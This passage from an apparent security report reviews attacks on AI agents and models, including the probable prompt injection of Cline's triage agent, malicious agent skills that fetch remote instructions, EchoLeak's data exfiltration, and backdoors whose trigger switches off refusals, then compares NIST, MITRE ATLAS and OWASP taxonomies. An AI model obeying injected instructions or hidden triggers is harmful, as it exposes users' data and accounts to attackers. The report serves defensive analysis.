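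Holzbauer and colleagues' 0.52% is a share of cases that scanners had already flagged, not of the 238,180 skills mentioned in their abstract, and it leaves out ClawHub. It also depends on a check that an attacker could pass by writing a project to match the skill. But their work gives good reason to distrust high rates from scanners. Individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all checked, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged only 33.

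Confirmed malicious skills seem uncommon, but common enough that people should check every skill before installing it. None of these rates covers tool descriptions.

### Controls that carry over

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. Khan recommends letting a triage agent read files and use a few GitHub commands, but not run a shell or edit anything. Cline removed its agent altogether, and Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only. He compares what Cline had done to giving every GitHub user access to a shell. The limits also have to cover shared resources, because the triage workflow couldn't change Cline's code but could still affect the release through the cache.

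A coding agent on a developer's own computer needs limits too, because a skill can use whatever the agent can. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment that contains the current project but no publishing credentials. Asking the developer whether to trust a project is weaker protection. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q's plugins that could let a malicious project run commands automatically once the user had agreed to trust it.

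Short-lived credentials would have prevented the release of 17 February, because a token stolen earlier would have expired. With npm's trusted publishing, an approved workflow proves its identity to the registry and gets temporary permission to publish. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases of Cline used this method, but the old token still worked. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

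Even so, short-lived credentials alone wouldn't have stopped an attacker already running code inside an approved release workflow. That attacker could have published immediately, with a genuine record of where the release was built. Separating triage from release deals with this problem. Cline's release workflows no longer use the cache, and Khan also recommends publishing trial versions under a separate name with separate credentials.

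People who download packages can also protect themselves. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the unauthorised release 14 minutes after publication because it came from a user account and lacked the usual provenance record. A company that waited two days before accepting new versions would have avoided the release, but waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

### Controls that work less well on text

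Pinning a dependency to one version stops it from changing unexpectedly. Skill marketplaces could do this by keeping their own copies of skills, but some only link to GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories, which an attacker could have taken over by registering the former owners' account names. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads.

Keeping a fixed copy of a skill doesn't help if the skill tells the agent to fetch new instructions from a website. The marketplace may review a harmless document, and the website's owner can change the instructions afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, and 21% of the malicious ones, fetched instructions or code this way. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, regularly fetched new instructions for a reported 1.5 million users. The researchers didn't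 accuse Moltbook's operator of misusing this, but whoever controlled the site could have directed all of those agents.

Pandey and colleagues explain that a skill's permission list, written by its author, lets the agent use the listed tools without asking but doesn't block any others. Of 6,061 skills with readable settings, 770 had such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. A phone app, by comparison, can't use the camera if the operating system has refused it permission.

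Malicious skills are harder for scanners to detect than malicious pickle files, because an instruction to upload a file may be the purpose of one skill and an attack in another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their scanner's most serious alerts caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular ones. The detection rate is inflated, because they had found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged. A marketplace can still use such alerts to decide which skills a person should review first.

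### The five questions for Cline and malicious skills

| Question | The Cline release | A malicious skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Someone with the stolen token; the probable first step was open to anyone with a GitHub account | The skill's publisher, or someone who takes over its repository |
| What can they change? | Probably an issue title at first, then cached files, and finally the published package | Instructions and scripts, and any text the skill fetches later |
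| At what stage? | Software development, then distribution | Distribution, with the harm usually starting while the agent works |
| Who is harmed? | Developers who install the package, and the project's reputation | The agent's user, and anyone whose data or accounts the agent can reach |
| Where can a defence act? | In the triage agent's access, the separation of workflows and the handling of credentials; downloaders can check provenance or wait | In marketplace review and fixed copies, and in the user's limits on the agent |

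## One government taxonomy with two halves: NIST AI 100-2

The attack on Cline probably combined a prompt injection, altered cache files and a stolen token. Specialists in these areas often use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. NIST's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance that gives machine-learning researchers and security engineers a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British government AI institutes wrote the current edition, dated March 2025.

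### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They divide the document by type of system, into halves on predictive AI and generative AI, and apply the other four dimensions in each half.

| Dimension | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (pre-training and fine-tuning) or deployment |
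| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise | The same three, and misuse |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, labels, the model, source code or test inputs; access to queries | Control of training data, the model or outside resources; access to queries |
| Knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box) or minimal (black-box) | The same |

An availability breakdown prevents other people from using the system properly. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Security engineers usually call the last of these a loss of confidentiality, but NIST AI 100-2 uses "privacy" because machine-learning researchers tend to apply the word both to personal data and to secrets such as a model's weights. EchoLeak therefore counts as a privacy compromise even if the stolen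 file is a price list.

The taxonomy's division can hide a similarity between attacker capabilities. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign controls a test input, while someone who emails Copilot's user controls a resource. Both change what a trained model takes in, but the taxonomy lists each capability in only one half.

Two of the dimensions, stage and capabilities, correspond closely to the questions we ask about each case in this report. No dimension covers who is harmed, because the goals describe damage to the system, although Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim of an indirect prompt injection is often the system's main user.

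### The two indexes compared

The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. In a presentation about the edition, Vassilev suggests that companies could use the index to build products that check compliance, and universities to plan courses.

Since 3 June 2025, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on page x, which a future revision may correct. That page contains the whole predictive index and the start of the generative one. The table below follows the uncorrected index, so a few entries may change. It omits the "NISTAML" prefix from each identifier.

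| Attack | What the attacker does | Predictive index | Generative index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (.013) | Inserts or changes training data | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Trains the model to respond to a trigger | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning (.024) | Changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs | Integrity | Integrity |
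| Membership inference (.033) | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Privacy | Privacy |
| Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Supplies a tampered model | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| Model poisoning (.011) | Changes the weights to make the model useless | Availability | – |
| Clean-label poisoning (.012) | Poisons data without controlling its labels | Availability, integrity | – |
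| Energy-latency (.014) | Sends queries that waste time and energy | Availability | – |
| Clean-label backdoor (.021) | Plants a trigger without controlling the labels | Integrity | – |
| Evasion (.022) | Alters an input at time of use | Integrity | – |
| Black-box evasion (.025) | Does the same with little knowledge of the model | Integrity | – |
| Model poisoning (.026) | Changes the weights to cause chosen errors | Integrity | – |
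| Model extraction (.031) | Works out the weights or architecture from queries | Privacy | – |
| Reconstruction (.032) | Recovers training data | Privacy | – |
| Property inference (.034) | Learns a general fact about the training data | Privacy | – |
| Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Plants instructions in content the model reads | – | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Prompt injection (.018) | Gives the model malicious instructions as its user | – | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
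| Misaligned outputs (.027) | Makes the system's output serve the attacker | – | Integrity |
| Prompt extraction (.035) | Steals the system prompt | – | Privacy |
| Leaking information from user interactions (.036) | Gets the model to draw information out of its user | – | Privacy |
| Training data attacks (.037) | Attacks pre-training or fine-tuning | – | Privacy |
| Data extraction (.038) | Gets the model to reveal data from its training or input | – | Privacy |
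| Compromising connected resources (.039) | Takes private data from systems the model can reach | – | Privacy |

The predictive index has 15 identifiers and the generative index has 13. They share five, four of which concern attacks on a model's development or supply. This overlap fits the two backdoor experiments described earlier, which share a structure. NIST AI 100-2 also says that defences against poisoning largely overlap between the two halves.

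The indexes make the fields look further apart than the rest of the document does. They list model extraction only under predictive AI, but the generative half describes an experiment in which Carlini and other researchers recovered part of the structure and weights of commercial language models using only queries. Reconstruction and data extraction have different identifiers, although both can recover training data. The generative half also describes injected instructions that make a model waste time on a background task, much like an energy-latency attack. That paragraph's identifier, .017, is missing from the index, as is .016, which covers availability attacks through indirect injection in general.

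The case for listing evasion and jailbreaking separately is stronger. Vassilev and colleagues note that some automated jailbreaks use techniques first developed to fool text classifiers. But a jailbreaker doesn't have to limit changes to the input the way an image attacker does.

Some attacks need an entry from each half because the target contains both predictive and generative AI. The EchoLeak email, for example, evaded Copilot's injection classifier, a predictive model (.022), and contained instructions for a generative one (.015). Taking data from Copilot's connected files also matches .039. Three months before Aim Security published EchoLeak, Vassilev and colleagues warned that attackers might send data out through the way an application displays images.

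Microsoft's chatbot Tay is also hard to place in one half of the taxonomy. Tay learned from its conversations, and in 2016 Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day by talking to it. It generated open-ended text, but NIST AI 100-2 discusses it in the predictive half, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter.

### Why a classifier has no counterpart to misuse

In a misuse attack, someone deliberately gets around the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, such as refusal training or a system prompt. NIST AI 100-2 doesn't divide misuse by subject, because the same techniques often work for different kinds of forbidden content.

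The owner of a traffic-sign classifier has no reason to withhold any of its answers, because a correct answer is harmless. An attacker can therefore do harm only by making the classifier give wrong answers, which is an integrity violation. A jailbroken language model can do harm even when its answers are accurate, for example by giving a user working instructions for a weapon.

People can misuse classifiers too, for example by using face recognition to stalk someone. But the owner would normally prevent this by controlling access to the system. A stalker who got around that control would be bypassing a login or breaking a contract, not overcoming restrictions the developer trained into the model.

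Treating misuse as a separate goal is more useful than classing it as an integrity violation, because doing so identifies the cases in which the user and the owner want different things. Misuse could arguably be both, since a model trained to refuse certain requests fails at part of its job when it complies.

The generative index lists only prompt injection under misuse, which is too narrow. The text of NIST AI 100-2 also describes attackers who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, or poison its training data so that a trigger works as a universal jailbreak. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor of the second kind, with a trigger that switches off refusals. Its identifier would be .023, which the index lists under integrity and privacy but not misuse.

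### What the taxonomy leaves to ordinary cybersecurity

Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks that look more like ordinary hacking, including those on the platforms that run AI systems, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This limit is reasonable because a catalogue of everything that can go wrong with software would be too long to use, but several of the attacks in earlier sections extend beyond it.

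A malicious pickle file probably falls outside the taxonomy, because it runs its code whether or not the model has learned anything. The wording leaves some doubt, because the predictive half says that in supply-chain model poisoning, suppliers may add "malicious code" to a model or its components. Taken literally, this includes a pickle that opens a reverse shell. But its example is an attacker who manipulates the random numbers used in training to make the model do worse on chosen classes, which is much closer to a backdoor.

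The altered chat template falls between several entries:

- Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) is the closest, because the attacker tampers with a component that comes with the model. But in the generative half, control of a model means being able to change its weights, and the template attack leaves those alone.
- Backdoor poisoning (.023) matches the trigger and the hidden behaviour, but nobody trains the model to produce them.
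- Indirect prompt injection (.015) matches the way the instructions reach the model. It assumes, however, that the attacker controls a resource such as a document or web page, not part of the model's own package.

Control of source code, which can include third-party libraries, would suit this attack better, but only the predictive half lists this capability.

The probable first step in the attack on Cline matches indirect prompt injection, and the taxonomy's short section on agents warns that attackers may hijack an agent to run code. Classifying this step is a little awkward, though, because the difference between direct and indirect injection depends on who the main user is. The injection was indirect if the triage agent's main users were Cline's maintainers, but direct if the main user was the person who posted the issue and received the reply. The later steps, which involved the cache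 and the token, belong to ordinary cybersecurity.

This taxonomy therefore has a term for how the attack probably began but not for how it reached developers' computers. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that securing AI systems will require combining AI-specific defences with secure software development, and that it remains to be seen whether some important issues fall outside both fields. The chat template seems to be an issue that does.

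NIST AI 100-2 also cites research showing that someone can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful after ordinary quantization. This attack has no identifier of its own, though supply-chain model poisoning probably covers it. For the boiler company, this means even a copy quantized in good faith could be dangerous, and testing the original wouldn't reveal the problem.

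### The earlier edition and the missing update

The previous edition, dated 2023 but published in January 2024, had the same five dimensions and the same two types of AI. It also left attacks on platforms to traditional taxonomies, but its contents list includes a section called "Deserialization Vulnerability". Deserialization is what a program does when it loads a pickle. The 2025 edition has no such section, so its scope is more consistent, but it is less useful to someone worried about malicious model files.

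The fourth goal, misuse, also changed. Two co-authors, writing for Cisco, say that the earlier edition already included misuse as an extra category for generative AI. However, that edition's contents list uses the heading "Abuse Violations", and only in the part on indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition makes misuse a general goal, defined as bypassing the owner's restrictions, and its main example is a user who jailbreaks the model.

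The terminology for attacks by users improved, but not consistently. The earlier edition called them "direct prompt injection". The 2025 edition uses the broader name "direct prompting attacks" and treats jailbreaks as one type. It keeps "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones, such as a company's system prompt. The index still lists them all under the older, vaguer term "Prompt Injection".

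Supply-chain attacks don't fit neatly among the goals in either half because they are a route into a system, and an attacker who uses it may want to cause any kind of harm. According to a Cisco article by its authors, the taxonomy leaves these attacks out of its diagrams because they are not a violation specific to a model. The index still lists them at the same level as integrity and privacy.

When NIST (2025) released the 2025 edition, it said it planned to update the report every year. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, and in November 2026 NIST's page for the taxonomy still showed the March 2025 version and the notice about page x. The lack of an update matters most for agents, which the 2025 edition covers in two paragraphs, saying that research on them is "still in its early stages".

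### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Both organise attacks by tactics, the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques, the ways of achieving those aims. An analyst can therefore describe a chain of steps, such as the one that probably led to the Cline release, more naturally with ATLAS than with NIST's index, where each entry is a single attack.

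ATLAS covers both fields. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had a single matrix of 15 tactics and 66 techniques, and 33 case studies. In one classical case, which Vassilev and colleagues also cite, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, which led the service to misclassify that family. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes the catalogue as covering machine-learning pipelines, language-model applications and agents.

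That September version also began grading techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. "Feasible", for example, means researchers have shown that a technique works in an academic setting. NIST's index has no such grades, so a reader can't tell from it whether an attack is common or has only worked in a laboratory.

ATLAS has also changed faster than NIST's taxonomy. In 2025 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in November 2025, 18 more than in September. The first update of 2026, to which Zenity also contributed, added more agent techniques. Zenity's article about that update warns in particular that agents operating a web browser may obey malicious instructions that seem to fit the task. Precise totals for 2026 are harder to establish because,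 according to an unsigned web page titled *MITRE ATLAS*, the published figures for later versions come mainly from Vectra AI, a security vendor, and not from MITRE's own records.

In February 2026 MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, and looked for techniques that attackers depend on and defenders could block. According to MITRE's unsigned page on the investigation, it identified seven new techniques. By May, MITRE (2026) was developing software that imitates attacks on AI systems so that defenders can practise against them. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and MITRE planned to connect the software to Caldera, its existing tool for simulating intruders.

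Traditional cybersecurity taxonomies are also changing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) announced that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK would include AI-focused techniques. NIST assumes that these taxonomies will cover whatever its own leaves out. The planned additions make that assumption more plausible, but they don't settle where an altered chat template belongs.

OWASP keeps the fields further apart than NIST or MITRE does, with separate risk lists for machine learning, language models and agents. Short lists suit a team that builds only one kind of system. The boiler company would need at least two, since its assistant is both a language-model application and an agent, and it would need the machine-learning list if it also ran its own spam filter. According to the unsigned page, someone has matched ATLAS techniques to all ten categories in OWASP's agent list. That would let the company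 move between ATLAS and that list, but it wouldn't connect OWASP's three lists to each other.

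## Why researchers and practitioners have been slow to merge

There is better evidence of a gap between people who study attacks on machine learning and people who build or protect products than of one between specialists in classical and generative systems. OWASP has separate risk lists for machine learning, language models and agents, but that doesn't show that separate groups of people work on those risks. Some researchers clearly work on both classical and generative systems.

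### Whether the two fields are really separate

A direct test would collect papers on attacks against classifiers and papers on attacks against language models, then count how often researchers from the two groups write together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ran this kind of test on AI safety, which they associate with keeping very capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which deals more with fairness and present harms. Their method would also work for classical and generative security, although their numbers don't apply to those fields.

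They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then labelled each author by the keywords in his or her papers and measured

$$h = \frac{\text{co-author links between people in the same field}}{\text{all co-author links}}.$$

For authors with at least two papers, $h$ was 83.1%. Whether that is high depends on the sizes of the fields. If one field supplies a share $p$ of the authors and everyone picks partners at random, the expected $h$ is roughly $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 50% for equal fields, but 82% if one is nine times as large as the other. Safety and ethics had almost the same number of papers, and the separation was also well above what Roytburg and Miller got by shuffling the labels.

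Even so, the 83.1% needs careful interpretation. About half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. The overall figure is also higher than those for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%), presumably because of how it counts authors with mixed records.

A similar study of classical and generative security would have trouble choosing keywords, because both fields use "backdoor" and "poisoning". It would also have to decide how to classify someone who wrote about images in 2019 and jailbreaks in 2024. That person connects the two fields without having worked with anyone from the other one.

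Several researchers have worked on both classical and generative-AI security. Carlini co-wrote the 2019 advice on testing image defences, the 2023 work on poisoning web-scale datasets and the 2025 attacks on language-model defences. Rando has worked on both poisoning and jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly applied a classical attack to language models and found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

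The fields also share conferences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) lists 16 review papers on AI security. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) published one on black-box adversarial attacks in 2024 and one on membership inference against language models in 2025. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an older and broader conference, published a review of certified robustness in 2023 and accepted one on jailbreak filters for 2026.

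These examples rule out a complete split, but a few well-known people can connect two groups that otherwise ignore each other. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a field to 90.7%. Classical and generative security could have the same pattern, which a list of prominent names wouldn't reveal.

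### What companies knew about attacks on their models

Most of the evidence on practitioners dates from 2020 to 2023. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Twenty-two of the organisations were in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so they should have been better prepared than most.

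Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they didn't, while three government organisations gave no clear answer. (The number that lacked the right tools is 25 of 28 in the paper's introduction but 22 of 25 in its detailed results.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was mainly worried about targeted phishing emails and malware.

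*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who worked with machine learning and also found fairly low awareness of security and privacy. Later papers report either 72 or 83 participants. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, reports that almost two thirds of the participants rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had heard of none of the attacks the survey named, which included evasion and poisoning.

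The next survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), was larger, with 139 practitioners answering an anonymous online questionnaire. Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. Some had seen evasion or poisoning happen at work, but respondents seemed to worry more about ordinary problems such as poor access control and stolen computing resources. The true level of awareness was probably lower than these figures suggest, because nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined, feeling that they knew too little or that the subject had nothing to do with them.

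These three studies came out before ChatGPT, so they can't show what companies know now, and they covered mainly classical systems. Two studies from 2023 deliberately did the same. One recruited only people with experience of predictive models, and the other excluded anyone who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The surveys therefore show that classical research had not reached many of the people it was meant for, but not whether people who build language-model applications ignore classical research, or the reverse.

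### What researchers study and what companies fear

Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation to name the one attack that would hurt it most.

| Attack | Organisations that named it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering training data from the model) | 4 |
| A backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples made from physical objects | 0 |
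| Attacks on the machine-learning supply chain | 0 |
| Vulnerable software libraries | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so small differences are not meaningful. But adversarial examples, the field's most famous subject, came far behind poisoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that companies worried about poisoning because they remembered what had happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They also note that the organisations had no cars or drones, which may be why none of them picked physical attacks. No organisation picked supply-chain attacks either, which looks like the worst omission in hindsight, since the malicious files on Hugging Face and the unauthorised release of Cline both reached their victims through the supply chain.

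Appel describes the same mismatch in the wider literature. Most attack research deals with evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. This doesn't prove that researchers chose the wrong attacks to study, because Kumar and colleagues measured what practitioners feared, and the people they asked knew little about the attacks.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, from a team with full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. It concludes that the usual adversarial examples were not a significant concern for such systems. Most real attackers can't make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and they have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes.

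Many of the weaknesses they found were outside the models, in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it worked on data they were never meant to receive. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. They also noticed that attackers rarely succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the system, so they recommended that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. The paper doesn't identify the products, and other companies' systems may have different faults. Still, its advice to protect the whole system and not just the model is close to what the NCSC later advised on prompt injection.

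Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions behind six common attacks with answers from 271 practitioners. They asked who could access a company's training data, its model, and the model's inputs and outputs. Usually people either could query the model and see its outputs or had no access at all. All six attacks were possible at some companies, but researchers often assumed that an attacker could alter more of the training data or send more queries than is realistic. For example, if an outsider can access only 1% of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks won't work.

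The later experiment with 250 poisoned documents partly answers this criticism, because those documents were a tiny share of the training data. Language-model developers also train on web pages that almost anyone can write, whereas few companies train their own classifiers on such pages. The attacker in EchoLeak needed only an employee's email address. Research on generative systems has sometimes assumed a more realistic attacker than classical research did, though some of the strongest jailbreak attacks still need a great deal of computing power or full access to a model's weights.

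### Training and vocabulary

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 28.7% of participants reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but only 18% reported knowledge of both that and security. More than a third of the people who reported knowing about adversarial machine learning therefore didn't report knowing about security in general, though almost all of them reported knowing about machine learning.

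Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found the same attitude in 21 interviews with data scientists and engineers recruited on a freelancing site. Several participants believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. Hardly any had encountered adversarial machine learning in the training their jobs required, and most of the material on it was in research papers, which they found hard to learn from. The study was designed to identify obstacles, not to measure how common each one is.

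Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness rose with years of machine-learning experience but was unrelated to education level or field of work. If training were the main cause, field of work should have made some difference.

Missing vocabulary can also make people look less prepared than they are. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners. Thirteen mentioned a general defence such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned none. Eight of the 13 also mentioned a defence specific to machine learning, but they often treated it as a normal part of building a model rather than as security. One participant described criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system to commit fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. A survey that listed attacks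 by name would miss some of this knowledge. Separate taxonomies for classical and generative systems add to the problem.

For generative AI, the most relevant study is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who make or use collections of prompts for testing language models. It reports that the interviewees' training shaped how they understood the job. According to the study, people trained in reinforcement learning saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, and measured success by how many attacks worked and how varied they were. People trained in language processing saw it as recognising harmful content, and measured how well a system's labels matched human ones.

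The interviews don't support this idea very well, though it is plausible. Participants favoured search by 20 to 2. Only four gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background, while 14 mentioned language models or language processing. At least 12 of those 14 must therefore have favoured search, the view that the paper links to reinforcement learning. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and the researchers left out datasets about security exploits, so they probably missed the people closest to ordinary cybersecurity.

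The interviews may show how much the two fields have in common. Image researchers also describe their work as searching for an input that makes a model fail, and both groups report attack success rates. But one participant with a machine-learning background said he disliked research that was "all about rewriting prompts" because he thought it contributed little technically. If many classical researchers agree, that would help explain why some avoided jailbreaks, but this is one person's opinion.

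*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while those with a background in machine learning were not. The evidence is weak because the survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and a couple of different answers could have changed the result. The paper's text and its table also disagree about whether education or work experience in privacy made the difference.

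Red teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, which had taken it from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, an opinion paper by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), argues that people in AI adopted the name without most of the method. According to the paper, they look for flaws in a model and pay too little attention to the system around it, to monitoring or to what happens after someone reports a problem. It presents no data, but Evtimov and colleagues had made much the same complaint about research on image classifiers five years earlier.

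Differences in education therefore explain the gap between machine learning and cybersecurity fairly well, but they explain less of any gap between classical and generative researchers, because many of them studied the same machine learning.

### Who owns the problem inside a company

Even someone who knows about an attack may not be responsible for stopping it. Mink and colleagues found that companies often hadn't made it clear who should defend a model. Security teams had little contact with machine-learning teams, and machine-learning teams working on different parts of the same product had little contact with each other. Almost none of the study's participants had tested a model against attacks before release, and none reported watching for attacks afterwards, although they were used to testing and monitoring ordinary software.

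Kumar and colleagues saw companies leave machine-learning security to their suppliers. Security analysts often assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already safe from adversarial attacks because they came from large companies. One organisation that bought machine learning as an online service expected the provider to secure it.

This explanation also fits generative AI. Microsoft took so long to fix EchoLeak partly because it had to find the right teams. A language-model application also tends to have more owners than a classifier. If the boiler company's data scientist tests the model and its security team looks after the email server, neither may take responsibility for an injected email.

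Pressure to release products quickly probably makes this worse. Participants in Mink and colleagues' study described pressure to put other goals first, and Appel's review concludes that companies usually value a working product above a secure one. The people who test generative AI are also new to the work. Many of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants had been red teaming for only a few months, and they described the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the turning point. They had little time to read twenty years of research on spam filters and images. However, no study reviewed here compares fast-moving companies with slower ones, so the effect of speed is a reasonable guess.

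Unclear ownership is the best-supported explanation for the delay among practitioners. The evidence comes from interviews by two research groups, and the explanation fits companies that knew about a risk and still did nothing. It explains much less about researchers, who can choose what they work on.

### What researchers get credit for

Researchers depend on publications, and conferences seem to prefer attacks to defences. Zhang collected the papers cited in the 16 review papers and sorted them by hand into attacks and defences. Removing duplicates left 1,162 papers, 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Security conferences had published 2.10 attack papers for each defence paper, and AI conferences had published 1.12.

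The second number combines two very different groups of conferences:

| Type of conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE S&P 3.00, NDSS 2.33, ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00, ICCV 10.00, CVPR 4.64 |

Zhang suggests that the vision conferences favour attacks because adversarial examples became a standard way of showing that image models are fragile, while few defences lasted. Security and AI conferences therefore differ partly because they cover different subjects.

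The totals also depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review of black-box attacks accounts for 172 of the attack papers and only five of the defence papers, and the ratio falls to 1.10 without it. If a review of certified robustness, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, is left out instead, the ratio rises to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that a review's citations show how its authors chose to represent the field, not everything the field has produced. The reviews also take years to appear, so recent work is under-represented.

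Zhang gives several reasons why attacks might be easier to publish than defences. A researcher can get credit for using a known attack on a new target. An attack has to succeed only once, against one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attackers and leave the model useful. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, so some successful ones are never published.

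Zhang discusses two good objections. The first is that researchers may need to map the attacks before anyone can build sensible defences. Zhang replies that they have had years to map adversarial examples and membership inference, yet the gap grew between 2017 and 2022. The second is that enough defences exist on paper, and the real difficulty is making them work in products. Zhang partly accepts this and says the field should also reward engineering and maintenance.

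None of these counts compares classical with generative security. Zhang's appendix allows a rough comparison, because it also covers surveys of particular subjects. Three surveys of adversarial examples have ratios of 0.60, 1.81 and 3.57, while four surveys of language models have ratios of 0.81, 1.77, 2.18 and 5.13. The surveys are too few, and their ratios overlap too much, to show a clear difference between the two fields.

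Publication incentives probably both help and hinder the merger. Researchers get credit for applying a known attack to a new target, which gives classical researchers a reason to move into generative AI. They get less credit for checking whether an old lesson still applies, such as image researchers' advice on testing defences, which many language-model researchers neglected. Incentives may therefore explain why classical researchers moved into generative AI faster than their knowledge spread there.

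### Closed models and technical differences

Some classical methods need a model's weights, so researchers can't use them on the leading closed language models. Researchers who rely on these methods might therefore stay with image classifiers, although companies' classifiers weren't open either. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, outsiders could usually only send queries.

Researchers can no longer easily build a realistic copy of a deployed system. Almost any university could train an image classifier similar to the ones in use, but few could pay to train a leading language model. Researchers can still study smaller open models, and some have broken commercial filters from the outside. Closed models change how researchers work and may leave more of the work to the developers' own staff. None of the surveys tested whether closed models also keep classical researchers out of generative-AI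 security.

The technical differences between classical and generative-AI security vary a lot by type of attack. Jailbreaks are harder to define and score than attacks on an image classifier, but poisoning training data is much the same task with either kind of model.

If technical difference keeps researchers apart, people who study poisoning should work across the two fields more often than people who study jailbreaks. A co-authorship study could test this by calculating $h$ separately for each subject. If $h$ were about the same for both, training, employers or habit would be more likely causes of the divide.

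### The case for keeping the fields apart

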